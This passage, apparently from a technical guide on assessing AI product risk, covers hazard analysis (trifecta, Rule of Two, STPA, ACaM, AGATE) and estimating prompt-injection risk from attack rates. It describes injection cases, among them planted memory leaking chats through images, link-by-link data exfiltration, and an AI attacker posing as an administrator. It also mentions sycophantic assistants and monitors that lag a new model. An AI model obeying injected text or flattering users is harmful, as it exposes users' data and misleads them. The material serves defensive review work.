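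Evidence supports some of these entries, such as the planted memories in ChatGPT and the setup step in Anthropic's credentials exercise. Others, such as the one-sided web search, are guesses that need testing.

The table is most useful when the developer adds a feature. The new feature needs a new column, so the reviewer has to reconsider every old flaw, including those rated minor when the product could do less. The table also covers flaws that cause harm without an attacker.

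The table's main weakness is that each column covers only one feature. The ChatGPT leak needed both memory and pictures, and a reviewer who considered memory alone might have noted only that a planted instruction returns. Four features make six pairs, so covering the pairs would take another 30 cells. With twenty features, it would take another 950. The table also omits any flaw that nobody has written down, such as the software bug in the Therac-25.

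### The lethal trifecta

For data theft, a reviewer can use the shorter check in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

The reviewer applies this test to the system's combined capabilities, since each element may come from a different tool. A single tool can also supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and could then publish changes. Even a link that the agent offers the user can let private data out.

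The check does not depend on how well the model resists attacks. Willison dismisses filters that claim to stop 95 per cent of attacks, because a determined attacker will find the ones that get through. That argument becomes weaker as models improve. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any such defence could catch a malicious package presented as a routine step in running a project's tests.

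Reviewers also need to list the elements carefully. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the ordinary Claude chat, where the private data was Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. A reviewer who counted only mailboxes and files as private data would have missed this risk. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping Claude from following links on the pages it opens.

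The trifecta gives only a yes or no, which limits its use for judging a new feature. ChatGPT had all three elements before it had memory: the conversation was private, web pages were untrusted, and pictures offered a way to send data out. Claude's chat sandbox also had all three before Anthropic launched Cowork. A reviewer using the trifecta would have correctly flagged both products early, but would have gotten the same answer after the new features were added, even though the possible damage had grown.

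### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires an agent to read untrusted input, access private data and take actions such as sending messages, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must provide another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that a spam message could hijack. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A reviewer who objects to the combination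 can propose any of these three designs.

"Change state" is broader than sending data out, since it includes deleting a file or booking a hotel. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this because his own trifecta covers only data theft. He soon objected, posting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram marked untrustworthy inputs plus the power to change state as "safe", although that combination can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent with no access to the user's accounts could still fill in forms across the web on an attacker's behalf. One of the rule's authors accepted the objection, and Meta changed the diagram. The same author described the rule as a minimum bar, not a sufficient level of security.

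Human supervision is also weaker than the rule implies. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands.

An agent's configuration can also change during a session. A user might ask an agent to read web pages and then, ten messages later, connect her mailbox. Any instruction hidden in those pages is already in the model's input when the private data arrives. Meta allows configuration changes during a session if they block the attacker's path. For instance, an agent that has browsed the web may access internal systems after it permanently loses the ability to communicate. A reviewer therefore has to check the changes a session allows as well as its starting settings.

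Memory makes dangerous combinations harder to find. Meta treats a new session with a fresh context window (an empty model input) as a clean start, but an assistant with memory begins each session with text from earlier ones. If any of that text came from a web page, the agent has processed untrustworthy input before the user types anything. Meta doesn't specify whether an agent's memory counts as state. A cautious reviewer would count saving a memory as a change of state and treat every stored memory as untrusted unless the user approved it.

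Both checks also do little to detect flaws that no attacker exploits. For example, a chatbot that flatters people would pass both. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and sends her colleagues an email that reveals the appointment. If only trusted people can add events, this assistant satisfies the Rule of Two. To find the problem, a reviewer has to start from the possible harm rather than from a possible attacker.

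### STPA: starting from the harm

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a hazard analysis method, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state, where drivers once could not get their rental cars off the boats. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, and cars on a ferry move with their engines off. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived, even though all the devices had worked as designed.

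The method has four steps. The analyst decides which losses to prevent and which system states could cause them, draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out why someone or something might give them. The analyst then turns the results into constraints that the design must satisfy.

### A worked example: adding memory

Suppose a developer has an assistant that reads web pages and answers in a chat window, which can display pictures from the web. The developer wants to add a memory feature that lets the model save short notes. A separate program will put all the notes into the model's input at the start of each new chat. The developer knows that the model sometimes follows instructions in web pages, invents facts and agrees too readily.

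A *loss* is anything the people involved find unacceptable. For this launch, the losses might be a stranger obtaining the user's private information, the user coming to harm by following bad advice, or the user losing her saved information. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes at this stage, so "the model follows instructions on a web page" does not belong here.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The new assistant has at least three:

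- **Unapproved memory:** the assistant keeps a note that the user did not approve.
- **Wrong memory:** the assistant relies on a note that is false or out of date.
- **Disclosure:** the assistant sends the user's information somewhere she did not choose.

"The assistant reads an untrusted page" is not a hazard in this sense, because the assistant has to read such pages to be useful. Leveson and Thomas exclude "aircraft in flight" for the same reason.

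The analyst reverses a hazard to get a general constraint, such as "the assistant must keep only notes that the user approved". The analyst also adds a constraint for when this one fails, such as "if the assistant keeps an unapproved note, the user must be able to notice and remove it".

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what can give commands and what information comes back. It fits in a table here:

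| Controller | Commands | Information received | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ask a question, open a page, delete a note | Answers, and a notice when the assistant saves a note | Which notes influenced a later answer |
| Model | Save, change or delete a note; show a picture | The chat, page text and saved notes | Reliable evidence of who wrote each sentence |
| Memory program | Load notes into a new chat | Commands from the model | Where a note's content came from |
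| Chat window | Fetch a picture | The picture's address | Whether the address contains private data |

The last column shows most of the problems before the analyst considers any attacks. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its belief about the situation, and missing information can make that belief false. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The computer received a touchdown signal, treated the craft as landed, and switched off the thruster in mid-air. Switching it off would have been correct after a landing, just as saving a note would be correct if the user had really asked for it.

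The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities, applied here to saving and using a note:

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The user says she has stopped taking a medicine, but the assistant does not update its note | Wrong memory |
| Incorrect | The assistant saves a web page's instruction as the user's preference | Unapproved memory |
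| Mistimed | The assistant uses a new note before the user has had a chance to reject it | Unapproved memory |
| Wrong order | The assistant applies a correction first and the older note second, so the older note prevails | Wrong memory |
| Prolonged | The assistant still uses a note after the user has deleted it | Unapproved memory |
| Stopped early | The assistant saves "takes blood thinners" but loses "until March" | Wrong memory |

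The same checklist applies to the other commands. For the command that shows a picture, the most dangerous case is an image address that contains the user's information, because loading the picture discloses that information.

Last, the reviewer explains how these actions could happen. In Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, for example, the model mistakes an instruction hidden in a web page for the user's request and saves it to memory. Later chats then leak the user's messages through images, even though the memory program and the chat window both work as designed.

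Other scenarios involve no attacker. The user complains about a colleague, and the model agrees too readily and saves "her colleague is sabotaging her" as a fact. A month later, she asks for help with a formal complaint, and the assistant bases its advice on that note. In another scenario, she deletes a note, but the memory program has already copied its content into a summary that it keeps loading.

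From these scenarios the analyst can derive constraints specific enough to test:

1. Text from a page, file or picture must not create, change or delete a note unless the user approves the exact wording. The tester hides harmless requests in several hundred pages, phrased in different ways, and counts the notes that change without approval. The tester also sends save commands straight to the memory program, as a hijacked model would, and checks that it still waits for approval.
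2. The chat window must not fetch addresses that reveal the user's information. The tester saves a made-up secret, puts addresses containing it into replies in every version of the app, and looks for it in the logs of a test server. The test should include a secret spelled out through a series of fixed addresses.
3. After the user deletes a note, its content must not appear in any later chat. The tester deletes a distinctive note and searches the model's complete input in new chats, including any summaries.
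4. Saved notes must not make the assistant much less willing to disagree. The tester presents the same personal dilemmas with and without notes and compares the share of uncritical answers against a limit chosen in advance.

Ordinary programs outside the model can enforce the rules on saving, fetching and deleting, so one failure shows that the rules do not hold. Willingness to disagree depends on the model, and a reviewer can only measure it as a rate.

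The analysis covers only what is in its control structure, which here has a single chat window. But ChatGPT had several apps, and some lacked the link check. Each app would need its own row, and the developer would have to reopen the analysis whenever it released another.

### How older methods differ

Two older methods focus on things that break. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, an engineer considers how each component could fail and traces the consequences. A *fault tree* starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An engineer using failure mode analysis on the memory launch would probably identify a database that loses notes, but could easily overlook a memory program that stores a malicious note without error. Slides published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, make the same distinction between unreliable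 systems and unsafe ones.

A fault tree is more useful for a tolerated flaw than for an unknown one, because the developer can include "the model obeys a web page" as an event. The tree can then show that a leak also needs a memory write and an unchecked picture. But the engineer has to think of that combination before the tree can include it, and has to give each event a probability to estimate risk. Leveson and Thomas object that such calculations treat failures as random, which does not suit software or people. That assumption is even less suitable for an attacker who keeps rewording a request.

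The handbook reports that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found, along with many others. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the handbook, teach and promote the method, so this claim deserves some caution.

### STPA on AI systems

Doshi and colleagues used STPA on their calendar assistant. They listed the people it affects, what each person values, and how the assistant could damage what they value. The user values privacy, and the other people at a meeting value hearing about changes promptly. The analysis produced two requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and everyone attending must hear about each change.

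They then turned the requirements into rules that a program can check. One forbids emails containing event details that are private to the recipient. The other requires an email to each attendee directly after every change, so doing nothing can also be a violation. A program outside the model would apply such rules by blocking an action, requiring it, allowing it without asking, or asking the user to confirm it.

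To check the idea, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the system in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added, and the assistant could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The result applies to a simplified model, not a working product, and it depends on private data being labeled correctly. Doshi and colleagues also chose a narrow assistant because, they argue, precise requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose agent. That difficulty seriously limits the approach for products like ChatGPT or Claude.

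*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a much larger system, an AI company whose own engineers use a coding agent. One hazard it identifies is that the safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do. One unsafe control action is a command to stop the agent that arrives after the agent has done damage. The paper traces this delay to slow decision procedures and queued warnings, so the command can come too late even when staff make the right decision.

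Another of their methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to look for harm that arises when everyone works normally. It produced a scenario in which a company replaces its model overnight while the monitoring system is still tuned to the old one. Employees might also add permission exceptions, drop alarms that never seem to detect anything, and review more code in the same time. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. Reviewers who only assess launches would miss this because none of these changes is a launch.

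Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, so they could not confirm that any of this happens in practice. They also did not rank the hazards by severity or likelihood. They acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards, which is a reason to have two people do the analysis separately in a launch review and compare their lists.

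*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using STPA to check the coverage of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. None of these studies describes a company that used STPA before launching a feature, so it is unclear how many real problems the method would have caught.

### ACaM: mapping what an agent can do

Hazard analysis takes time and requires an accurate account of what each tool does. Developers often rely on a tool's description, which may be wrong. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads an agent's code instead.

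In the running example, an agent has one tool that fetches news and another that synchronises the user's preferences. The news tool keeps its access key in a shared storage area, and the preferences tool uploads everything in that area. Together they send the key to a server that doesn't need it, though this isn't stated in either tool's description.

ACaM first finds the agent's tools and the channels they use, such as files, network connections and shared storage. It labels the data in each channel as public, internal or secret, and traces where the data can go. It records 19 standard properties of every component, including whether the component reads secrets or runs generated code. A language model helps answer questions that depend on what the code means, but its answers cannot override the tracing results. ACaM then combines the answers and searches for dangerous routes through the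 whole agent, assuming that the model might call any available tool in any order.

Santra and colleagues checked the results by hand on 24 agents, including 14 in which they had planted leaks. ACaM scored 98.3 per cent on a scale that penalises both missed abilities and false alarms. Code tracing alone scored 93.4 per cent, and language models averaged 81.4 per cent with the best of several prompts for each agent. Language models were good at identifying where a secret started and where it left, but they failed to reproduce the full route 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for ACaM.

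They then ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents from public code repositories. It found 123 critical paths that could let someone run code or expose credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each one existed in the code. It also found about 1,800 less severe paths, mostly openings for prompt injection, but another AI agent confirmed those.

A path in the code does not prove that an attack would work, so the researchers built ten working exploits against nine of the agents. Six of the exploits let them run code of their choice. All ten succeeded when the agent used a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunt attempts, but all ten worked once the researchers phrased them more subtly. They did not try stronger models. Two of the exploits ran as the agent started up, before any model made a decision, so a better model could not have prevented them.

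ACaM costs about 77 cents and takes about one minute per agent, so a developer could run it before and after adding a tool and check only the new paths. Santra and colleagues did not test this use, but it would suit a launch review well. The program currently analyzes only Python and cannot inspect the code of tools that run on someone else's server. It marks anything it cannot resolve as unknown rather than safe. It also cannot detect flattery or bad advice, because these flaws don't involve the movement of forbidden data.

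### AGATE: tracking where data came from

Some dangerous combinations become visible only when the agent runs. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet record. The value is actually a server's password. Reading the file and updating the record are each routine, but together they would publish the password.

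AGATE checks an agent's actions as they happen, so it is not a pre-launch scanner. It handles permission and data separately. An approval counts only if it comes from the operator's settings or a real approval event, never from text the model has read. By default, an approval for a particular action expires after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE also stores fragments of the text that enters the agent and checks for them in whatever the agent tries to send or write. If the agent tries to change a protected memory file, AGATE saves a draft and waits for the operator to approve it. This resembles the constraint on saving notes in the worked example.

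The results show that such tracking is difficult, because matching fragments of text can miss a rewritten secret or block a legitimate report. In one test, AGATE blocked an attempt to delete email but allowed it after the agent reworded the request. The gate also issued denials in six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks, because those tasks also involve copying text.

A reviewer could still use this kind of record in testing before launch. AGATE logs the source and permission behind each decision, so a tester could see which document had influenced an unexpected action. But the log covers only what the agent did in the test, while ACaM also finds routes that no test took.

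### Letting a language model draft the analysis

Much of STPA is applying the same checklist to each command, which language models do quickly. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at this, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) argues that they could reduce safety engineers' workload. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to generate scenarios and a second to group them, but treated the results as candidates because the models could skew which scenarios were considered.

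*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors to expect. A model may cite a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist. It may write constraints that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe", or give one confident answer with no second opinion. The software around it may also fail to record which model and prompt produced each result.

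Their own tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Automatic checks then look for vague wording and unverified standards, and the tool will not normally produce a report for distribution until the errors are fixed. These checks can show that the analysis has all its required parts, but not that it has identified the important hazards.

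The tool's results depend heavily on the choice of model. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles it identified. A pair of strong models found 26, and a weaker pair found 15. They counted by matching words in the text, which shows whether a topic came up but doesn't measure the quality of the analysis. An earlier result, in which the tool suddenly covered everything, did not recur when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

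A drafting tool can have the same flaws that the reviewer is looking for. If it cites a standard that doesn't exist, it has made up a fact. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. For example, if the description includes text from a third-party tool, that text could contain an instruction to leave the tool out of the list of hazards. The reviewer can guard against this by listing the tools from the code and checking that the draft covers each one.

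## How can the change in risk be estimated?

Once a reviewer has found a dangerous combination, the developer needs to know how much risk it adds. A common measure is *expected loss*, the average loss over a period such as a month. For a tolerated flaw, a reviewer can calculate it from five terms:

expected loss = E × f × m × L × S

- E is exposure, the number of times the model meets content that could trigger the flaw.
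- f is the chance that the flaw fires when this happens.
- m is the chance that the safeguards miss the failure.
- L is the loss in each affected session.
- S is the number of sessions one failure affects, counting the first.

The formula also applies to flaws that can cause harm without an attacker. For example, the image-editing button on X mainly increased exposure, and the memory profiles in the sycophancy experiment raised f for three of the five models.

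### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant that only summarises web pages reads 10,000 pages with hidden instructions each month. The developer then launches a better model, which follows such instructions a tenth as often, and gives it access to the user's email. A failure used to waste $1 worth of the user's time, but now it leaks private messages, which costs $100. Later the developer adds memory, and each planted instruction lasts for five sessions.

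| Term | Web pages only | Better model with email | Email and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: hidden instructions met per month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| f: chance that the model follows one | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| m: chance that safeguards miss it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| L: loss per affected session | $1 | $100 | $100 |
| S: sessions affected per failure | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Expected monthly loss | $200 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

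Failures drop from 200 a month to 20 when the email feature is added, but the expected loss rises tenfold. A team that tracked only the attack success rate would report a large improvement.

The change in risk is easier to estimate than the risk itself, because dividing the new loss by the old one cancels every term that stayed the same. Here the developer can calculate that the loss rose tenfold (a tenth as many failures, each causing a hundred times the loss) without knowing how many poisoned pages exist. This works only if exposure stayed the same. In practice, access to email would increase exposure, because any stranger can send the user a message.

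### Terms that depend on each other

Multiplying averages can give a wrong estimate when the terms are correlated. For example, safeguards may tend to miss the same attacks that fool the model, so the reviewer should measure m on attacks that have already fooled the model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide data for such a measurement in *BrowseSafe++*. They gave fifteen models ordinary tasks on web pages with injected instructions, and separately asked the same models whether each page contained an attack. Models recognised the attack when asked separately in 74 per cent of the cases where they had followed the injection. Having the same model check each page for attacks would therefore have missed about a quarter of the successful ones. It would also have blocked many harmless pages, since even GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at this task, wrongly flagged about one in seven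 of them.

The chance of failure also depends on what the attacker wants. When Chen and colleagues let an attacker revise its text up to 64 times, the attacker changed Claude Sonnet 5's answer in 41 per cent of the tasks where that was the goal, but succeeded in only 8 per cent of the tasks where it had to change something in the application. A reviewer who multiplied the overall rate of 31 per cent by the harm from a change to the application, the more damaging outcome, would overstate the expected harm almost fourfold. It is better to calculate the expected harm for each outcome separately and add the results.

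*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), which engineers have long used for nuclear power plants, is a fuller version of this approach. The analyst starts with an event, such as an agent opening a poisoned page, and adds branches at each point where a defence could hold or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end. A new feature may add branches or change the probabilities on existing ones.

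*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to trace how AI hazards lead to harm and to estimate how likely and severe each harm is. It warns that the method needs substantial changes, partly because AI systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to inspect. Traditional PRA also focuses on technical failures, while AI can harm society more broadly. Assessors must still supply the probabilities, and a precise figure can hide a lack of evidence, as in AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine.

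### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. The formula that Xie and colleagues used for many paths through a system also works for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI models. With p = 0.001 and n = 100, the formula gives 9.5 per cent, well above the reported 5 to 6 per cent.

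Uneven difficulty can explain the gap. The reported rate is an average across the benchmark's 19 scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 1.9 per cent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 18, which makes the average 0.1 per cent. After 100 attempts, the attacker has an 85 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the weak scenario and still no chance in the rest, so the average is only 4.5 per cent. Further attempts can't raise it much, because an attack has probably already succeeded in the weak scenario and none can succeed in the others. If the same weakness were split evenly between two scenarios, the average after 100 attempts would be 6.5 per cent. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports results for Opus 4.7 that fall between these values, at 6.0 per cent when the model reasons at length before acting and 4.8 per cent when it does not.

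Rounding could also explain the gap. If the true single-attempt rate were 0.06 per cent, the formula would give 5.8 per cent even if difficulty were uniform. The results for an older model are clearer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. The formula predicts 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100, and rounding cannot explain differences that large.

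Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern when operating a computer. Anthropic gave an attacker 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All the successes came in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, attacks would have succeeded in about nine of them at that overall rate. The average therefore understates the risk to a user in the vulnerable scenario, and an attacker who learns where the weakness is can target it.

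In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow for uneven difficulty by assuming that success rates across scenarios follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of scenarios in which every attempt has failed is then roughly proportional to N^(−α). If α is 0.5, making 100 times as many attempts cuts that share to a tenth of its previous value. If all scenarios were equally difficult, the share would shrink far faster.

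In one study, researchers used 100 attempts per scenario to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They studied *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model, and assumed that attempts were independent. They also found that one attack method could be weaker than another on a single attempt but stronger by the fifteenth. A reviewer who compares two versions of a product after one attempt each may therefore misjudge which is safer.

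### Rare failures among many users

Independence is a more reasonable assumption when there is no attacker, because ordinary users do not coordinate their requests. If request i causes a failure with probability pᵢ, then the chance of at least one failure among n independent requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The riskiest requests often account for most of the risk, and a small test may not include any of them.

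*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the highest probability that any single request will trigger an unwanted behaviour once a product is in wide use. It measures this probability for each test request, including those that did not trigger the behaviour when first tried, then extends the trend in the ten highest values to a larger number of requests. In tests on misuse, it used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

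The forecasts are accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-thousand problem, but not to choose between two similar designs. They also assume that later requests resemble the test requests. A new feature is likely to break this assumption, because people will use it to ask for things they could not ask for before.

### Attackers who learn

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that an attacker learns nothing from failure. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, tested this assumption at OpenAI by giving an AI attacker the same number of tries in two conditions. In one, each try was independent. In the other, the attacker saw the target's responses and revised its text. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise, and this advantage grew with the number of tries.

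Seeing the results of earlier attempts helps an attacker only if it is good at learning from them. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker that saw its previous results over ten turns did no better than independent repetitions of its first attempt.

In November, Google DeepMind published what is probably the toughest adaptive test of 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes, could see each other's best attempts, and started with a collection of strategies that had worked before. Each agent had 20 tries per scenario, for a combined 320 tries per scenario.

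The researchers built 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user wanted to book a chemistry tutor, and the injected text tried to make the assistant record blood pressure readings. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 per cent by the end. At the early pace, the final figure would have been about 26 per cent. Successes should have become less frequent once only the harder scenarios were left, so the faster pace suggests that the attacker was learning, though with 100 scenarios some of the difference could be chance.

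The result depended heavily on the attacker. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, none succeeded in any scenario within 150 tries, so a developer who had tested with only those attackers would have recorded a success rate of zero. A developer therefore has to report which attacker was used to estimate f, and should repeat the test when stronger attackers become available, even if the product has not changed.

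The test does not directly measure the risk to users, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and gave the attackers harmless goals. A model that follows an injected instruction to record an irrelevant blood pressure reading might still refuse to steal a password. They chose harmless goals partly to separate a model's resistance to injection from its knowledge of security, and partly because harmless steps can combine into a harmful sequence.

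Real attackers may also have fewer chances to learn. Anthropic notes that they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker may practise elsewhere. OpenAI gave its attacker, GPT-Red, a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After testing many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents. Consumer products are easy to practise on because anyone can open an account. For such products, n should include the attacker's private attempts as well as those the victim could notice.

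### Why fixed attack lists understate risk

The simplest way to test a model is to replay a fixed list of known attacks, but developers can train on those attacks or block them, and attackers can write new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) made this point using twelve published defences that had seemed to stop nearly every attack. According to a summary by Kurakin and colleagues, attacks adapted to the defences raised the success rate from close to zero to over 90 per cent.

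Newer models show a similar gap. Chen and colleagues tried injections on seven agents, using mostly text found on real websites. Unrevised injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4 per cent of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. With revisions over up to 64 attempts, the range was 31 to 95 per cent. Part of the increase came from the extra attempts, so the increase does not measure the effect of learning alone.

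The fixed list also ranked the agents wrongly. On that list, GPT-5.5 failed in 0.5 per cent of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 in 2.1 per cent, so GPT-5.5 looked about four times safer. Against the adaptive attacker, GPT-5.5 failed in 65 per cent of tasks and Sonnet 5 in 31 per cent.

The Gray Swan figures for Opus 4.7 have some of the same weakness. According to the system card, Gray Swan chose the attacks from a pool that experts had refined against other models. Nobody revised them in response to Opus 4.7's answers, although Anthropic describes the 100 attempts as adaptive. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its newer models almost never failed it.

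Defences outside the model may be easier to assess, because clever wording has less effect on them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with an AI attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a conventional program that checked each answer before the user saw it held, letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* found a similar result with Progent, another defence outside the model. Standard attacks on Progent succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and adaptive ones 2.6 per cent. However, the researchers wrote the adaptive attack by hand, and a stronger attacker might do better.

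### Why a rate may not carry over

A low attack success rate in chat is weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a browser or a programming environment. Web pages and software projects contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and setup guides, so a malicious one is easier to disguise.

Anthropic tested several models in three settings with the extra safeguards switched off and the models reasoning before they acted. The table shows the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

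| Model | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about equally resistant to attacks in coding, but in browsing, attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. A good result in one setting therefore does not guarantee a good result in another. The attacks also differed between settings, so differences between a model's coding and browsing results can't be attributed to the setting alone.

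A reviewer also can't assume a change that helps in one setting will help in others. Anthropic found that letting Opus 4.8 reason before acting reduced the success rate of attacks in coding from 17.4 to 7.0 per cent. In browsing, the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5 per cent) than without it (17.8 per cent).

The effectiveness of the safeguards may change as well. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano to detect injections in the same pages as text and as screenshots. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, fell from 78 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots. If a developer switched a browser agent from reading text to viewing the screen, m could increase even if the detector stayed the same.

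The most useful test is to attack the actual product with the new feature on and then off. The attacker should have the same number of attempts against both versions and a chance to adapt to each. Without that chance, attacks written for the old version may fail against the new one for trivial reasons, such as a renamed tool.

### What nobody can estimate well yet

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents meet real attacks. Chen and colleagues collected about 1.1 million suspicious pages that a browser agent had visited over roughly a year, and AI judges found attempts to redirect the agent on 58,036 of them. Real attacks are clearly common enough to matter, but the count does not show what share of all pages contain one, because a detector or a keyword search had picked out the pages in the study. A new feature can also attract attackers, since an agent with access to email is a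 more valuable target than one that only summarises pages.

Rare large losses are also hard to estimate from experience. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,010. A developer who has seen 100 failures has a 90 per cent chance of having seen only $10 ones, and would then estimate the average at $10, about a hundred times too low. Agents with broad access are too new to have a record of losses long enough to correct this mistake.

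Expected loss also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Ten separate victims a month is the same average as 1,000 victims on one day every 100 months. A support team could help ten people a month but might not cope with 1,000 at once. A small trial would probably end before the large incident occurred. Prompt injection makes such incidents possible because, as Anthropic notes, one malicious text on a public page can affect every agent that reads it.

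Using several models may offer less protection than it seems to, because they can fail on the same tasks. In the adaptive test by Chen and colleagues, all seven agents failed in 284 of the 1,024 tasks, or 28 per cent. If their failures had been independent, multiplying the seven failure rates would give about 12 per cent. Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, failed in 314 tasks, and in 90 per cent of those all the others failed too. A reviewer should therefore not multiply the models' failure rates as if they were independent. The attacker wrote separate text for each agent, so the test doesn't show that one page would defeat them all.

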